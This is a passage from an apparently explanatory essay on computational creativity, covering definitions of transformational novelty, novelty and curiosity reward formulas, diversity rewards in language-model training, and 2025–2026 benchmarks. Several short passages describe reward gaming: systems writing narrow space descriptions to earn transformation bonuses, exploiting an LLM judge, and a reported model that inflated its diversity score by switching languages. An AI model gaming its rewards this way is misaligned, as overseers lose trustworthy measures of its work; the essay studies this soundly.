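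*Counterfactual Basis Extension and Representational Geometry* (2025) sets a stricter standard, based on the principle that the best theory gives the shortest total description of itself and the data. Suppose a theory takes 100 bits to state and leaves exceptions that take 400 bits to list. If a new concept adds 50 bits to the theory but cuts the list of exceptions to 200, the total falls from 500 bits to 350, and the learner should extend its conceptual space. If the exceptions have no pattern, the new concept doesn't shorten the list, and the learner should reject it.

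This standard would rule out most random axioms, but it might also rule out non-Euclidean geometry, a common example of transformation. Bolyai and Lobachevsky had no measurements that Euclid's geometry failed to explain, so adding another possible geometry would not have shortened anyone's description of the data at the time.

### Changing a learner's hypothesis

*Towards a Formal Creativity Theory* (Espírito Santo, Wiggins and Cardoso, 2024) defines transformation by what happens to a learner. In its example, a customer in a record shop names songs from a genre called "grey music", one at a time, to a shop assistant. The assistant never hears a definition of the genre and may revise a guess about its boundaries after each song. The current guess defines the assistant's conceptual space.

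Let σ be the sequence of artifacts that the learner has experienced, and M(σ) the hypothesis that the learner forms from them. Another artifact, a, is novel if it does not appear in σ. It is transformative if it changes the hypothesis:

M(σ followed by a) ≠ M(σ).

An artifact can be transformative, in the sense of changing a learner's mind, without being novel. Suppose that a learner has seen 2, 4 and 8 and concludes that the sequence consists of even numbers. The next number, 10, is novel but doesn't change this hypothesis. Then comes 7, which the learner takes for a misprint, so the hypothesis stays the same. When 7 appears again, it is no longer novel, but the learner now decides that the sequence can contain any whole number.

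Espírito Santo and colleagues prove that novelty is neither sufficient nor necessary using even simpler learners. One keeps the same hypothesis whatever it observes, and another adopts a new one every time its experience grows. These learners are extreme, but a sensible learner can also encounter new artifacts without changing its hypothesis. For example, a learner that correctly identifies a genre with infinitely many songs must eventually settle on a hypothesis, even though new songs keep arriving.

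An artifact must be novel to change the hypothesis of a learner that ignores order and repetition, because that hypothesis depends only on the set of artifacts the learner has seen. People do not seem to learn this way, since a scientist may dismiss an odd result once and take it seriously when it recurs. A reward given only for artifacts the learner has not seen would be given for the 10 and the first 7 but not for the second 7, even though the second 7 changed the learner's hypothesis.

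This definition is too broad, because it covers almost all learning. It compares hypotheses as program text, so a learner that adds a note about its confidence counts as having a new hypothesis, although its conceptual space is the same. Espírito Santo and colleagues also find that they can tell transformation from well-prepared exploration only by fixing a moment when preparation ends and exploration begins. If the learner in the example had seen both 7s during its preparation, it would have started with the hypothesis that any whole number can appear, and nothing would have been transformed. In real cases, they say, choosing that moment is subjective.

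### Counting what depends on a rule

If almost any change can count as transformation, it would help to know how much each change matters. Boden expects more surprising ideas when a change affects a more fundamental part of the space, and Schapiro and colleagues offer a way to measure this. They represent a scientific conceptual space as a graph in which each node is a constraint and an arrow from one node to another means the first depends on the second. Nodes that depend on nothing are axioms, and the rest are rules. The graph must be finite and have no cycles.

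A node's transformative potential is the number of other nodes that depend on it, directly or indirectly. The table shows a very simplified graph of astronomy before Copernicus.

| Node | Type | Depends directly on | All nodes that depend on it | Transformative potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: The Earth stands still at the centre of the universe | Axiom | None | C, D, E | 3 |
| B: Nothing in the heavens changes | Axiom | None | F | 1 |
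| C: The planets revolve around the Earth | Rule | A | D, E | 2 |
| D: A planet appears to reverse because it also moves on a smaller circle | Rule | C | None | 0 |
| E: Saturn's path around the Earth is wider than Jupiter's | Rule | C | None | 0 |
| F: Comets are events in the Earth's atmosphere | Rule | B | None | 0 |

Schapiro and colleagues prove that in any graph with at least one rule, the node with the greatest transformative potential is an axiom. The proof is short:

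1. Take the rule with the most dependents, and call it r. In the table, r is C, with two.
2. Because r is a rule, it depends on some other node, u. Here u is A.
3. Everything that depends on r also depends on u, and so does r itself. So u has at least one more dependent than r.
4. No rule has more dependents than r, so u cannot be a rule. It must be an axiom.

The theorem allows a rule to outrank an axiom, as C, a rule with two dependents, outranks B, an axiom with only one. The result follows almost directly from the definition of dependence, so it is not evidence about how scientists make discoveries. Schapiro and colleagues use the model to explain why certain changes had such wide effects, and do not try to reconstruct the steps that led to those changes.

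Transformative potential measures a change's reach, not its value. It counts the nodes that depend on the one being replaced, so the count is the same whatever the replacement is. Copernicus replaced the Earth with the Sun at the centre of the system. An astronomer who put Jupiter there instead would have changed the same axiom, with the same three dependents, so a reward proportional to the count would be the same for both astronomers.

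The count also depends on how finely someone divides the graph. If an astronomer replaced F with separate statements about ten comets, B would have ten dependents and overtake A, although the astronomy had not changed. A system that could draw its own graph could raise its score this way.

Even the division between axioms and rules is partly a choice. Geometry books usually start from the parallel postulate and derive the rule that a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees, but given the usual background assumptions, mathematicians can also derive the postulate from the rule. The geometry is the same either way, but the choice of axiom changes which statement has the greater transformative potential.

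### Who draws the space?

In *Universe of Thoughts*, the label similarly depends on which assumptions someone chooses to list, because the transformational procedure may change a problem's assumptions but not its requirements. One test problem is to control traffic on a one-lane bridge. If someone listed "cars cross in order of arrival" as an assumption, a policy that sends groups of cars from each side in turn would be transformational. If nobody had listed that assumption, the same policy would satisfy all the rules and count as exploration.

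The labels can still describe useful differences in procedure. In tests with the language model GPT-4o, the transformational procedure did best on the bridge problem and on designing an electricity tariff. In tests with Qwen3-14B, the exploratory procedure did best overall on scientific hypothesis-generation tasks. Asking a system to question its assumptions can therefore produce different results from asking it to improve an existing solution. This is a reason to keep both procedures, but it doesn't show that a finished artifact has one correct label.

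Researchers also disagree about which programs transform anything. Hung and Choy claim transformational creativity for their program, but *Evaluating AI Musical Creativity* (2026) reclassifies it as combinational because it recombines users' material by fixed rules. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) suggests more broadly that AI agents cannot approach transformational creativity while they rely on predetermined tools, because those tools reflect how the domain is currently understood.

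That argument would rule out transformation in any program, because every program has fixed code at some level. But fixed code can edit rules that the program stores as data, as Bundy's example of changing the axioms of group theory shows, and describing a program only by its code misses such changes. Under the definition of Espírito Santo and colleagues, by contrast, a program transforms something whenever it revises a guess. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* makes a more defensible claim, that testing for transformational creativity is an open and perhaps unsolvable problem.

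Boden says that musicologists, literary critics and historians of art and science define the conceptual spaces. This can work for an established style, because experts have had time to study many examples. But a novelty reward has to score artifacts as they arrive, often in areas that no historian has described.

In those areas the designer has to describe the space, and the reward depends on the description. The branched carbon skeleton gets a bonus for transformation if the designer describes the space as "straight chains", but not if the description is "no loops". If the description is "any arrangement of four atoms", no skeleton can ever get the bonus. The chemistry is the same in all three cases. A system allowed to write the description itself could choose a very narrow one and get the bonus for ordinary finds.

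An overseer can limit this problem by writing down the rules that define the space before the system starts and preventing the system from editing that copy. "Transformational" would then mean only that an artifact breaks a listed rule. In a formal domain, a program could check this. In art or open-ended research, the overseer would first have to notice which assumptions people were making, and an unlisted assumption could change without anyone recording a transformation.

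## How is novelty turned into a reward, and which kind does each formula pay for?

For most novelty rewards, the designer picks a number that a program can compute for each artifact, such as its distance from earlier artifacts or a model's error in predicting it, without referring to the rules of a conceptual space. The system's reward rises with that number, so the kind of novelty it is rewarded for depends on which differences between artifacts change the number.

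### Distance to past behaviour

Novelty search, the method that solved the hard maze in 39 of 40 attempts, pays for being far from earlier artifacts. The designer supplies a list of features that describe an artifact's behaviour and a way to measure the distance between two descriptions. The program keeps an archive of past artifacts and scores a new one, x, by its mean distance to its k nearest neighbours:

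ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)],

where μ₁ is the nearest neighbour, μ₂ the next nearest, and so on. The search then repeats four steps:

1. Run each candidate and record its features.
2. Compute its score, ρ.
3. Add it to the archive if the score exceeds a threshold.
4. Copy the highest scorers with small random changes.

In the maze, the only feature was the robot's final position. Suppose the archive holds three robots, which finished at A = (0, 0), B = (6, 0) and C = (3, 4), and k = 2. Candidate P finishes between A and B. Candidate Q reaches a part of the maze that no robot has visited. Candidate R finishes exactly where C did, but a fault in the simulator let it pass through a wall that C had to go around.

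| Candidate | Finishes at | Distance to A | Distance to B | Distance to C | Mean of the two nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (3, 0) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Q | (6, 8) | 10 | 8 | 5 | 6.5 |
| R | (3, 4) | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |

R is the only candidate that broke a rule of the maze, and it has the lowest score. Its 2.5 does not depend on the wall, since a robot that repeated C's route exactly would also score 2.5.

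The designer could add a feature for the number of walls crossed and count each wall as 12 units of distance. R would then be 12 units from C and 13 from A and B (√(5² + 12²) = 13), so its score would rise to 12.5, the highest of the three. But the designer would have to think of wall-crossing in advance and decide how much distance each wall should count for. A robot that then crosses two walls only has a higher value on a feature the designer already measures.

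Any distance likewise needs fixed features, so it rewards exploration inside the space those features describe. It can reward a transformational artifact when the rule change happens to alter the recorded features, for example if a robot passes through a wall into an unvisited room. A robot that entered the same room by the door would get the same reward. A distance also gives no extra reward for recombination. If the features are size and speed, a large, slow animal that combines old traits scores well only because no earlier animal is close to it.

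Richer features reduce the problem. Novelty search still solved the maze reliably when its inventors recorded each robot's position 200 times per run. R would earn some reward under that scheme because its path differs from C's, but only for taking an unusual route.

Rewarding distance also rewards pointless differences when nothing limits them. The inventors removed two outer walls from the hard maze, so that robots could wander off into empty space and finish somewhere new without learning to navigate. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, and goal-based search solved it in 2.

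### The best item of each type

Quality-diversity search also requires artifacts to be good. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe an algorithm called MAP-Elites that does this with a grid. The user chooses a measure of performance and a few features, then divides each feature into ranges. If the artifacts are robots, the grid might have a cell for each combination of height and weight, and the aim would be to find the fastest robot for every cell. After placing some random robots, the program repeats three steps:

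1. Pick a robot from the grid at random and make a changed copy, sometimes by crossing it with another robot.
2. Measure the copy's height, weight and speed.
3. Put the copy in its cell if the cell is empty or the copy is faster than the occupant, which the program then discards.

A slow robot can survive if it is the fastest of its size, and its descendants may become the best in some distant cell. A single ranking would eliminate such unpromising designs.

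The grid rewards exploration, but its size limits how much. With ten ranges for height and ten for weight, the search can fill an empty cell at most 100 times. After that, the program keeps a new robot only if it outperforms the one already in its cell. Suppose one cell holds a robot that walks at 2 metres per second, and the search produces its first hopping robot, which has the same height and weight but moves at 1.9. The program discards the hopper. If the hopper moved at 2.1 metres per second, it would replace the walker, but only because it was faster. Mouret and Clune acknowledge this limit, describing the population as diverse "at least according to the dimensions of the feature space".

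### Prediction error and the noisy television

Another approach is to train a model to predict what will happen next and to reward the agent when the model is wrong. If the model predicts the observation ŝ and the agent then observes s, the reward is the size of the error:

reward = ‖ŝ − s‖.

Researchers call this a curiosity reward. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), an agent trained only on this reward made significant progress through the first level of Super Mario Bros.

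Prediction error can detect a rule change that nobody listed. A model trained on robots that stop at walls will predict that R stops too. When R appears on the other side, the error is large and R earns a large reward, as long as the model's observations include the moment of crossing.

Pure noise also produces large prediction errors. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) explains that when outcomes are random, even a perfect model keeps making errors, so the agent will seek out the most random events it can find. The researchers tested this by putting a television in a maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents learned to reach the goal consistently after long training.

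*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) uses a simpler test where the size of the effect is easy to see. An agent moves around a grid of 900 cells, each showing 200 pixels that are either 0 or 1. Half the cells always show the same pattern, while the other half show a new random pattern on every visit. The best guess for a random pixel is ½, which is always wrong by ½, so the average error in the random half can't stay below √(200 × ½²) ≈ 7.07 however long the model trains.

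The agent with the prediction-error reward soon spent all its time in the random half. After 35,000 steps, its model's mean error on the predictable half was 7.11, about what it would get by guessing ½ for every pixel. An agent that moved at random, with no reward, ended with an error of 2.35, so in this test rewarding surprise was much worse than giving no reward.

### Learning progress and compression progress

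The first proposed remedy, according to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), was to reward errors that shrink over time:

reward = error before learning − error after learning.

If studying a pattern cuts the model's error from 10 to 6, the agent receives a reward of 4. Once the model's error on random patterns has settled near 7.07, further study doesn't reduce it, so the agent receives almost no reward.

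Learning progress is hard to measure. On Bhaskara and Wang's grid, rewarding the drop in error after each update gave a final error of 2.94. This was far better than rewarding the error itself but worse than moving at random, because the drop after a single update is a poor predictor of how far the error could eventually fall. Their own method trains a second network to estimate the error that will remain after learning ends, and rewards the current error minus that estimate. Its final error was 1.86. Random movement works well on a grid without obstacles, and Bhaskara and Wang have yet to test their method in richer environments.

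Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, use a second network to estimate the error the model's previous version would have made, and reward the agent for how much the error has fallen since. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that this reward is zero exactly when the model has learned nothing. Their agents explored more of a noisy three-dimensional maze than agents trained with earlier curiosity rewards.

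Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, gives the idea its most general form. The agent stores everything it has observed and keeps looking for shorter ways to encode the record. Its reward is the number of bits saved:

reward = length of the record before − length of the record after.

The new concept in the earlier example, which cut a description from 500 bits to 350, would earn a reward of 150. Newton's law of gravity would earn far more, because one short formula shortens the record of many falling objects. General relativity would earn a further reward for explaining deviations from Newton's predictions. Schmidhuber reserves the word "discovery" for unusually large savings.

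Compression progress rewards the learner for any regularity it did not already know, whether it came from exploration, recombination or transformation. A change of rules that simplifies a large part of the record can bring a larger reward than any discovery made under the old rules. Compression progress also measures the value of such a change better than counting the statements that depend on the changed axiom. For example, putting Jupiter at the centre of the universe would affect many statements but save no bits.

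Non-Euclidean geometry is a harder case because it simplified no existing measurements. But Schmidhuber's agent can also earn reward by creating data. It might write down a list of strange theorems and then save bits by finding that they all follow from one changed postulate. Saccheri wrote down such a list but never found this shorter description of it.

Rewarding learning progress also has two problems. An agent can keep earning reward by learning things nobody needs to know, such as new ways to arrange the silverware, an example from Zhang, Lehman and colleagues. It can also earn reward twice for the same lesson. The simple formula measures progress only on the example the agent is currently studying, so the agent loses no reward when it forgets an old lesson and earns it again by relearning.

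### Rewards that peak at moderate novelty

Schmidhuber points out that an agent should be bored both in a dark room, where it can already predict everything it sees, and in front of white noise, which it will never be able to predict. Compression progress is therefore highest somewhere in between.

A designer can also build in the peak directly. If n is an artifact's novelty score and m is the preferred level, one simple formula is

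reward = m² − (n − m)².

With m = 3, the formula gives maze robot P a reward of 9, R 8.75 and Q −3.25. It would discourage a system from producing noise that is far from everything in the archive. But in this example it also gives a negative reward to Q, the only robot to reach a new part of the maze, while an exact copy of C still gets 8.75.

A fixed peak is a poor way to reward transformation, because an idea that breaks a shared assumption may at first look as remote as noise. Schmidhuber says that no ratio between the expected and the unexpected is objectively ideal. The right ratio depends on what the observer already knows, so a designer who fixes m in advance has to guess how the observer will change.

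### Surprise that changes the rules

Grace and Maher's *Specific curiosity as a cause and consequence of transformational creativity* (2015) connects surprise to transformation more directly. It extends Wiggins's framework so that a system's space rules give each artifact two numbers, its likelihood of appearing in the domain and the system's confidence in that estimate. An unlikely artifact is inexplicable if the system's confidence was low and unexpected if its confidence was high, and only unexpected artifacts cause surprise.

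Grace and Maher illustrate this with an imaginary recipe generator. Early in training, it encounters its first slow-cooked dish. It rates the eight-hour cooking time as unlikely, but with low confidence because it has seen few recipes, so it updates its rules. Later, after training mostly on Western recipes, it predicts with high confidence that ginger goes with butter, sugar and flour. A recipe for chicken with ginger and soy contradicts that prediction. A reward based on prediction error would count both dishes, while one based on Grace and Maher's definition of surprise would count only the chicken.

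One proposal treats transformational creativity as surprise, measured by how much an artifact changes what the system knows about the domain. The generator can also pursue such changes deliberately, by working out which expectations an artifact violated and searching for other artifacts that violate them. After chicken paprikash, which combines a flour-thickened sauce with curry-like spices, it might try a similar sauce with chocolate, or a curry baked in a pie.

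This formula rewards transformation more directly than the others, since the score rises when a particular rule fails. But the rule is only the system's own expectation. Chicken with ginger and soy was not new to the person who posted the recipe, and a generator trained on a wider range of recipes would not have scored it as surprising. The definition by Espírito Santo and colleagues has the same problem, since it counts almost any learning as transformation. An artifact can also violate a confident expectation because it is bad, as a cake containing gravel would. Grace and Maher therefore require artifacts to be valuable as well, and their example uses users' ratings to measure value.

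### A language model as judge of interestingness

Simple formulas miss much of what people mean by "interesting". Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, argue that attempts to write such a formula by hand keep failing because agents find ways to satisfy it with trivial differences. Their alternative is to have a language model judge which tasks people would find interesting. OMNI chooses an agent's training tasks in three steps:

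1. Give each task a weight that rises with the agent's recent learning progress on it.
2. Prompt a language model with a description of the environment, some examples of good choices and a list of the tasks that the agent already does well. The model predicts which other tasks people would find interesting.
3. Multiply the weight of every boring task by 0.001, then rescale the weights into probabilities.

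One test used Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. It included 15 tasks chosen as interesting, 90 boring ones, such as collecting a particular number of pieces of wood, and 1,023 extremely difficult ones. Without the judge, an agent making equal progress on all the interesting and boring tasks and none on the difficult ones would spend 86% of its practice on boring tasks. With a judge that labelled every task correctly, that would fall to 0.6%. In the experiments, agents trained with OMNI outperformed agents that used learning progress alone.

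*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) extends the method to tasks that a language model writes as code. The program retrieves the most similar tasks from an archive, and a model judges whether the new task is interesting compared with them. This resembles novelty search, except that the model's judgment replaces the average distance.

A learned judge partly avoids the limit on distances, which fix in advance the features that count. Hughes and colleagues define interestingness by the observer's choice of loss function, meaning the features the observer considers worth predicting. A language model given a full description of R's run might pick out the wall-crossing as remarkable even though nobody had listed it as a feature. But if the description gave only the final position, the model could not tell R from a copy of C.

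It is less clear that a judge can go beyond existing human taste. Zhang and colleagues expect language models to know what is interesting because people constantly write about what interests or bores them. This is a good reason to think that a model can reproduce existing taste, but *A Matter of Interest* (2025) found that some models do this better than others. It compared 12 language models' judgements of mathematics problems with those of 63 crowdworkers and 48 participants in the International Mathematical Olympiad.

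Even a judge that agreed perfectly with people could reject a valuable idea, because experts sometimes do. Saccheri, a capable geometer, thought his own theorems absurd, and a judge trained on the geometry books of 1733 would probably have agreed with him. A judge trained today may have learned some general signs that a strange idea is worth pursuing, because its training text also describes how mathematicians later came to value those theorems, along with many other ideas that experts first rejected.

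Neither study tests this possibility. The Crafter study fixed in advance which tasks counted as interesting, and the judge mostly had to recognize numerical repeats. The mathematics study used existing competition problems and took human opinion as the standard. The evidence so far shows that a learned judge can filter out trivial variations that simpler formulas count as novel, but not that it can recognize a good idea that goes against existing taste.

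A system could also learn to exploit the judge. OMNI reduces this risk because the judge only affects which tasks the agent practises, and the agent earns its reward by completing them. If the judge's rating were the reward, a system that wrote its own descriptions could learn to make dull work sound interesting.

### Diversity in the training of language models

Developers also add novelty rewards when training language models, mainly because ordinary reinforcement learning makes a model's answers more alike. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes this effect using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. When k is large, such as 512, trained models do worse than the models they started from because many of their attempts repeat the same few answers.

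Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, multiply two scores:

reward = quality × diversity.

The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's reward is its quality multiplied by its diversity. An answer's diversity is the fraction of the other answers that differ from it in meaning, as judged by a trained classifier. Suppose a request for a joke about programming produces two puns on the word "bug", one different joke and one string of nonsense. Each pun differs from two of the other three answers, so its diversity is ⅔, while the different joke and the nonsense each have a diversity of 1. A pun with a quality of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.6. The different joke has a quality of only 0.7 but gets a higher reward, 0.7. The nonsense has a quality of 0, so its reward is 0.

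The combined reward worked well in tests. Training one small model for quality alone cut its average number of distinct answers on a test of variety from 5.28 to 2.08. With the combined reward, the average was 5.49, and the answers also won more quality comparisons. On competition mathematics, another small model trained with the combined reward succeeded on 26.9% of single attempts, compared with 23.4% after training for correctness alone.

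The choice of diversity measure mattered a great deal. When Li and colleagues instead counted four-word sequences that appeared in no other answer, the single-attempt rate fell to 22.5%. The model had often raised its diversity score by switching to another language or adding remarks about how hard the problem was. This reward hacking and R's low score in the maze both happened because the features did not match the differences the designers cared about.

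Even the better measure rewards variety within one batch of answers, which is a weak form of novelty. A joke that everyone knows gets the full diversity score if no other answer in the batch uses it.

Other methods compare answers with a longer record. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) computes a diversity bonus from a pre-trained model's internal activations, so it measures novelty in features the model has already learned. *ExTra* (2026) stores numerical summaries of past answers to each problem. Like novelty search, it rewards new answers that differ from past ones, but only if they are correct.

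*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) uses surprise instead of distance. A frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning measures how surprising the reasoning in each correct answer is. Write s for that surprise, μ for the average among correct answers to the same problem and σ for their standard deviation, a measure of how spread out they are. Then

z = (s − μ)/σ, limited to the range from −2 to 2,

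reward = ordinary reward + α × z.

For example, let μ be 40, σ be 10 and α be 0.1. A correct answer with a surprise of 55 has z = 1.5 and earns 1.15 instead of the usual 1. A correct answer with a surprise of 90 has z = 5, but the limit cuts this to 2, so it earns 1.2. The limit stops the model from raising its reward indefinitely by making its reasoning stranger. Incorrect answers get no bonus.

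The frozen copy serves the same purpose as Taylor's starting description, since a type of reasoning that was rare at the start keeps receiving a bonus after it has become common. The researchers chose a frozen copy because they expected that measuring surprise with the current model would make the target drift during training and weaken the pressure for diversity.

Rewarding only correct answers prevents the noisy-television problem, but whoever writes the checker then decides which answers can count. If an answer key assumes Euclid's geometry, a model that finds a triangle whose angles add up to 270 degrees gets no bonus, however good its reasoning. These bonuses therefore reward new routes to answers that the checker already accepts. Experiments are needed to determine whether they lead models to new strategies or only bring out ones the models already had.

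*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats diversity as a sensible response to not knowing exactly what people want, and uses no novelty bonus. It replaces the single reward function with a range of possible ones and scores a set of answers together. Suppose a user is equally likely to want a funny speech or a serious one, and the system can offer two drafts. Two funny drafts have a 50% chance of including the right kind, while one of each is certain to include it. This approach rewards variety only when some plausible preference would justify it, so noise gets no reward. But the designer has to supply the range of preferences, and an idea that fits none of them gets no reward either.

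## Which kinds of novelty do AI systems produce now?

Researchers have built tests around Boden's three kinds of novelty, and in 2026 AI systems settled famous open problems in mathematics. These two sets of evidence at first seem to conflict. In controlled tests from 2025, small models almost never found a new approach to a problem, but a proof OpenAI released in October 2026 relies on a construction that an expert on the problem called completely new.

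### Three kinds of mathematics problem

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, separate the three kinds by controlling what a model practises on. Programs generate the problems from 40 templates, so the researchers can change one thing at a time. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by reinforcement learning on about 1,000 problems per setting. Then they gave it problems that differed from the practice set in one of three ways:

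- **Exploratory** problems are harder versions of familiar ones. A model that has practised counting rectangles inside an octagon must count them inside a twelve-sided figure.
- **Compositional** problems need two skills that the model has practised separately, such as finding common factors of whole numbers and solving polynomial equations.
- **Transformative** problems look familiar, but the practised method fails or becomes far too laborious.

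One transformative problem involves counting words. In a practice problem, the model might count the five-letter words it can make from three c's, two a's and two t's. Going through the cases works well because there are only six ways to choose how many of each letter to use, which together give 130 words. In the test problem, the model must count the words of length n when there are n − 1 copies of each of three letters. The number of cases now grows with n, but it is quicker to take the 3ⁿ words possible with unlimited letters and subtract the three that repeat a single letter n times. The answer is 3ⁿ − 3, or 240 when n is 5.

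The model did best on exploratory problems. On logic puzzles, which it solved 30% of the time before training, it gained 61 points at the practised difficulty and 53 points on harder puzzles. In geometry, it gained 31 points at the practised difficulty and 8 points on harder problems. Training had little effect on combined skills. The model improved by nearly 70 points on one geometry skill, but by only about 6 points on most problems that required two practised skills, and not at all on problems that combined common factors with polynomials.

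On transformative problems the trained model often scored 0%. It gained 10 points in one setting, but when the researchers read its working, they found it was still using the old method, which happened to work on the easiest test problems. In another setting, the task was to find the rank of a matrix, which is the largest number of its rows that can be chosen so that none is a combination of the others. The untrained model already solved 70% of the transformative problems in that setting. Training raised its score by 56 points on the familiar problems but lowered it by 30 points on the transformative ones. A reward for correct answers can evidently reduce novelty when all the practice problems suit one method.

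"Transformative" has a weaker meaning here than in Boden's work. Subtracting three words from 3ⁿ breaks no rule of arithmetic. In Wiggins's terms, the model has to change its search rules but not the rules that define the space. A score of 0% therefore shows that the model stayed with the search rules it learned in training, which is a more ordinary failing than being unable to change a conceptual space.

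### Learning to solve the unsolvable puzzle

An overlapping team then asked whether reinforcement learning can teach a model something it could not do at all. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces DELTA, a benchmark in which the model writes programs. Some of its puzzles are based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry. In one family, the program must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. The researchers invented both the puzzles and the programming language, so the model could not have seen solutions before.

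Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, failed every puzzle in this family even with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary reinforcement learning could not help, because it compares 16 attempts at the same puzzle and reinforces the better ones, and none is better if all 16 score 0.

The researchers got around this in two stages:

1. They gave partial credit. A program that passed 6 out of 10 checks would earn 0.6, so the model had something to improve. The gains levelled off after about 100 steps, with almost no program passing every check.
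2. They went back to rewarding only programs that passed every check. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% did. Then the success rate jumped, and it ended near 100%.

This result is good evidence against some researchers' claim that reinforcement learning only makes a model better at what it can already do, but it doesn't quite rule the claim out. A model that succeeded once in 100,000 attempts would still fail all 12,800 attempts in the test (128 at each of 100 puzzles) about 88% of the time. Training may therefore have strengthened a strategy the model already had but almost never used. Whether the strategy was new hardly matters to users, who would never have seen it without the training.

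The recipe does not always work. On a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, the model never wrote a fully correct program, even with partial credit. Practising on other puzzles first helped only if they were similar in structure. Pattern-matching puzzles prepared the model well, but equally difficult puzzles that treated the colours as binary digits did not.

DELTA also has a version of the three-way test. The model writes programs that predict where a ball will be after bouncing inside a container, and the researchers vary the container, the ball and the forces. The table compares DELTA's results after training with OMEGA's.

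| What the test problems required | OMEGA, mathematics | DELTA, bouncing balls |
|---|---|---|
| A harder version of a familiar problem | Gains of 53 points on logic puzzles and 8 on geometry | 50–75% correct on slightly harder problems, under 10% on the hardest |
| Two skills practised separately | Gains of about 6 points in most cases | 60–70% correct on several combinations, from near zero |
| A new approach | Often 0% correct | Near zero |

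Tests of recombination have produced conflicting results. Sun and colleagues suggest that programs are easier to combine because their parts fit together as modules. Code for a moving container and code for gravity can be separate parts of one program, while a mathematics problem may require a single argument that uses two skills together. If so, whether a model can recombine ideas depends on how easily those ideas can be separated into modules.

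The two tests gave consistent results on new approaches. In DELTA, the transformative cases included balls whose starting positions make them repeat the same path forever, and the trained model almost never handled them. But the models in these tests were small by the standards of late 2026 and had only a few hundred steps of training on narrow sets of problems, so the results are better evidence of what that kind of training does than of what the best systems can do.

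### Whales, mattresses and bread

More recent evidence about recombination comes from *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans*, which reports tests of 35 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on connecting things with no obvious relationship. The benchmark, KOMBINE, has three tasks.

In the association task, the model builds a chain of true statements from one thing to the other. One model linked radio to the Milky Way through the hit song "Vincent", its subject Vincent van Gogh, and his painting *The Starry Night*. In the analogy task, the model matches relationships and uses the match to invent something. A blue whale's skin hosts barnacles and a mattress cover hosts dust mites. Since a vacuum cleaner removes the mites, one model proposed a drone that removes barnacles from whales. In the blending task, the model finds one abstract description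 that fits both things, then designs a concept with features from each.

On average, the models produced a valid association 59% of the time, a valid analogy 53% and a valid blend 43%. Blends usually failed because the model's abstract description didn't fit both things. When asked to blend photosynthesis with bread, for example, Fable 5.1 described both as having air pockets made by living gas exchange, which is true only of bread. When the description did fit both, the new concept was coherent 97% of the time.

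Seventy-five people recruited online did much worse, succeeding on 22% of associations, 33% of analogies and 13% of blends. They were ordinary adults, not inventors, and any question they skipped counted as a failure. A panel of three language models judged the answers, and people agreed with the panel's unanimous verdicts 75% of the time. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that current models are good at finding workable combinations of unrelated ideas.

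AI systems are less good at finding inventions that differ from each other's. Of 2,070 inventions, 412 shared at least two properties with an invention that another model produced from the same pair. Asked to blend opera with documentary film, one model proposed a "testimony opera" and another a "docu-opera", and both used archival footage and took their melodies from recorded speech. Overlap was more common for blends (37%) than for analogies (3%), and models from the same company overlapped more often than models from different ones. A novelty reward that compares a system's artifacts only with its own past artifacts would not detect this overlap, so it would give the docu-opera full reward even if every other model had already produced it.

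### The argument that agents cannot transform

In *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (April 2026), Giorgio Franceschelli and Mirco Musolesi argue that agents built on language models achieve combinational and exploratory creativity but not transformational creativity. Newer agents can write their own tools, so they no longer depend entirely on tools that reflect their developers' understanding of a domain. But a language model still writes these new tools by predicting what is likely to follow in human text, so Franceschelli and Musolesi expect them to fill gaps in the existing conceptual space without changing it.

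Franceschelli and Musolesi make the same point using Ord's categories. In their view, agents interpolate and extrapolate but do not hyperpolate, which would require going outside the domain's existing dimensions. GPT-5.2 found a new formula in theoretical physics by simplifying a series of expressions and spotting the pattern behind them. Franceschelli and Musolesi accept that the formula was new but count it as extrapolation. They also think that current models can work from established premises but can't formulate original ones.

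The argument is weakest where it moves from "likely" to "possible". A language model gives some probability to every sequence of words, including one that describes a geometry nobody has thought of, so the argument can establish only that such an output is rare. Training can make rare outputs common, as DELTA showed with its puzzles. Franceschelli and Musolesi make an exception for training that pushes a model away from human habits, but developers now use reinforcement learning so heavily that the exception may cover many of the systems people care about.

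Their paper is more useful for specifying what would count against their view, such as an agent that invents a new programming paradigm, starts an unprecedented artistic style or derives a new non-Euclidean geometry. They set this standard before the results of autumn 2026, so they could not have chosen it to exclude those results.

### The mathematics of 2026

The year's first famous AI result fits their view well. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can have five such pairs, if they form two equilateral triangles that share a side. Erdős conjectured that for large n the maximum number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the 80-year-old conjecture with a counterexample that used ideas from a distant field, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). The model recombined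 existing ideas, and OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck says in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that it "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming".

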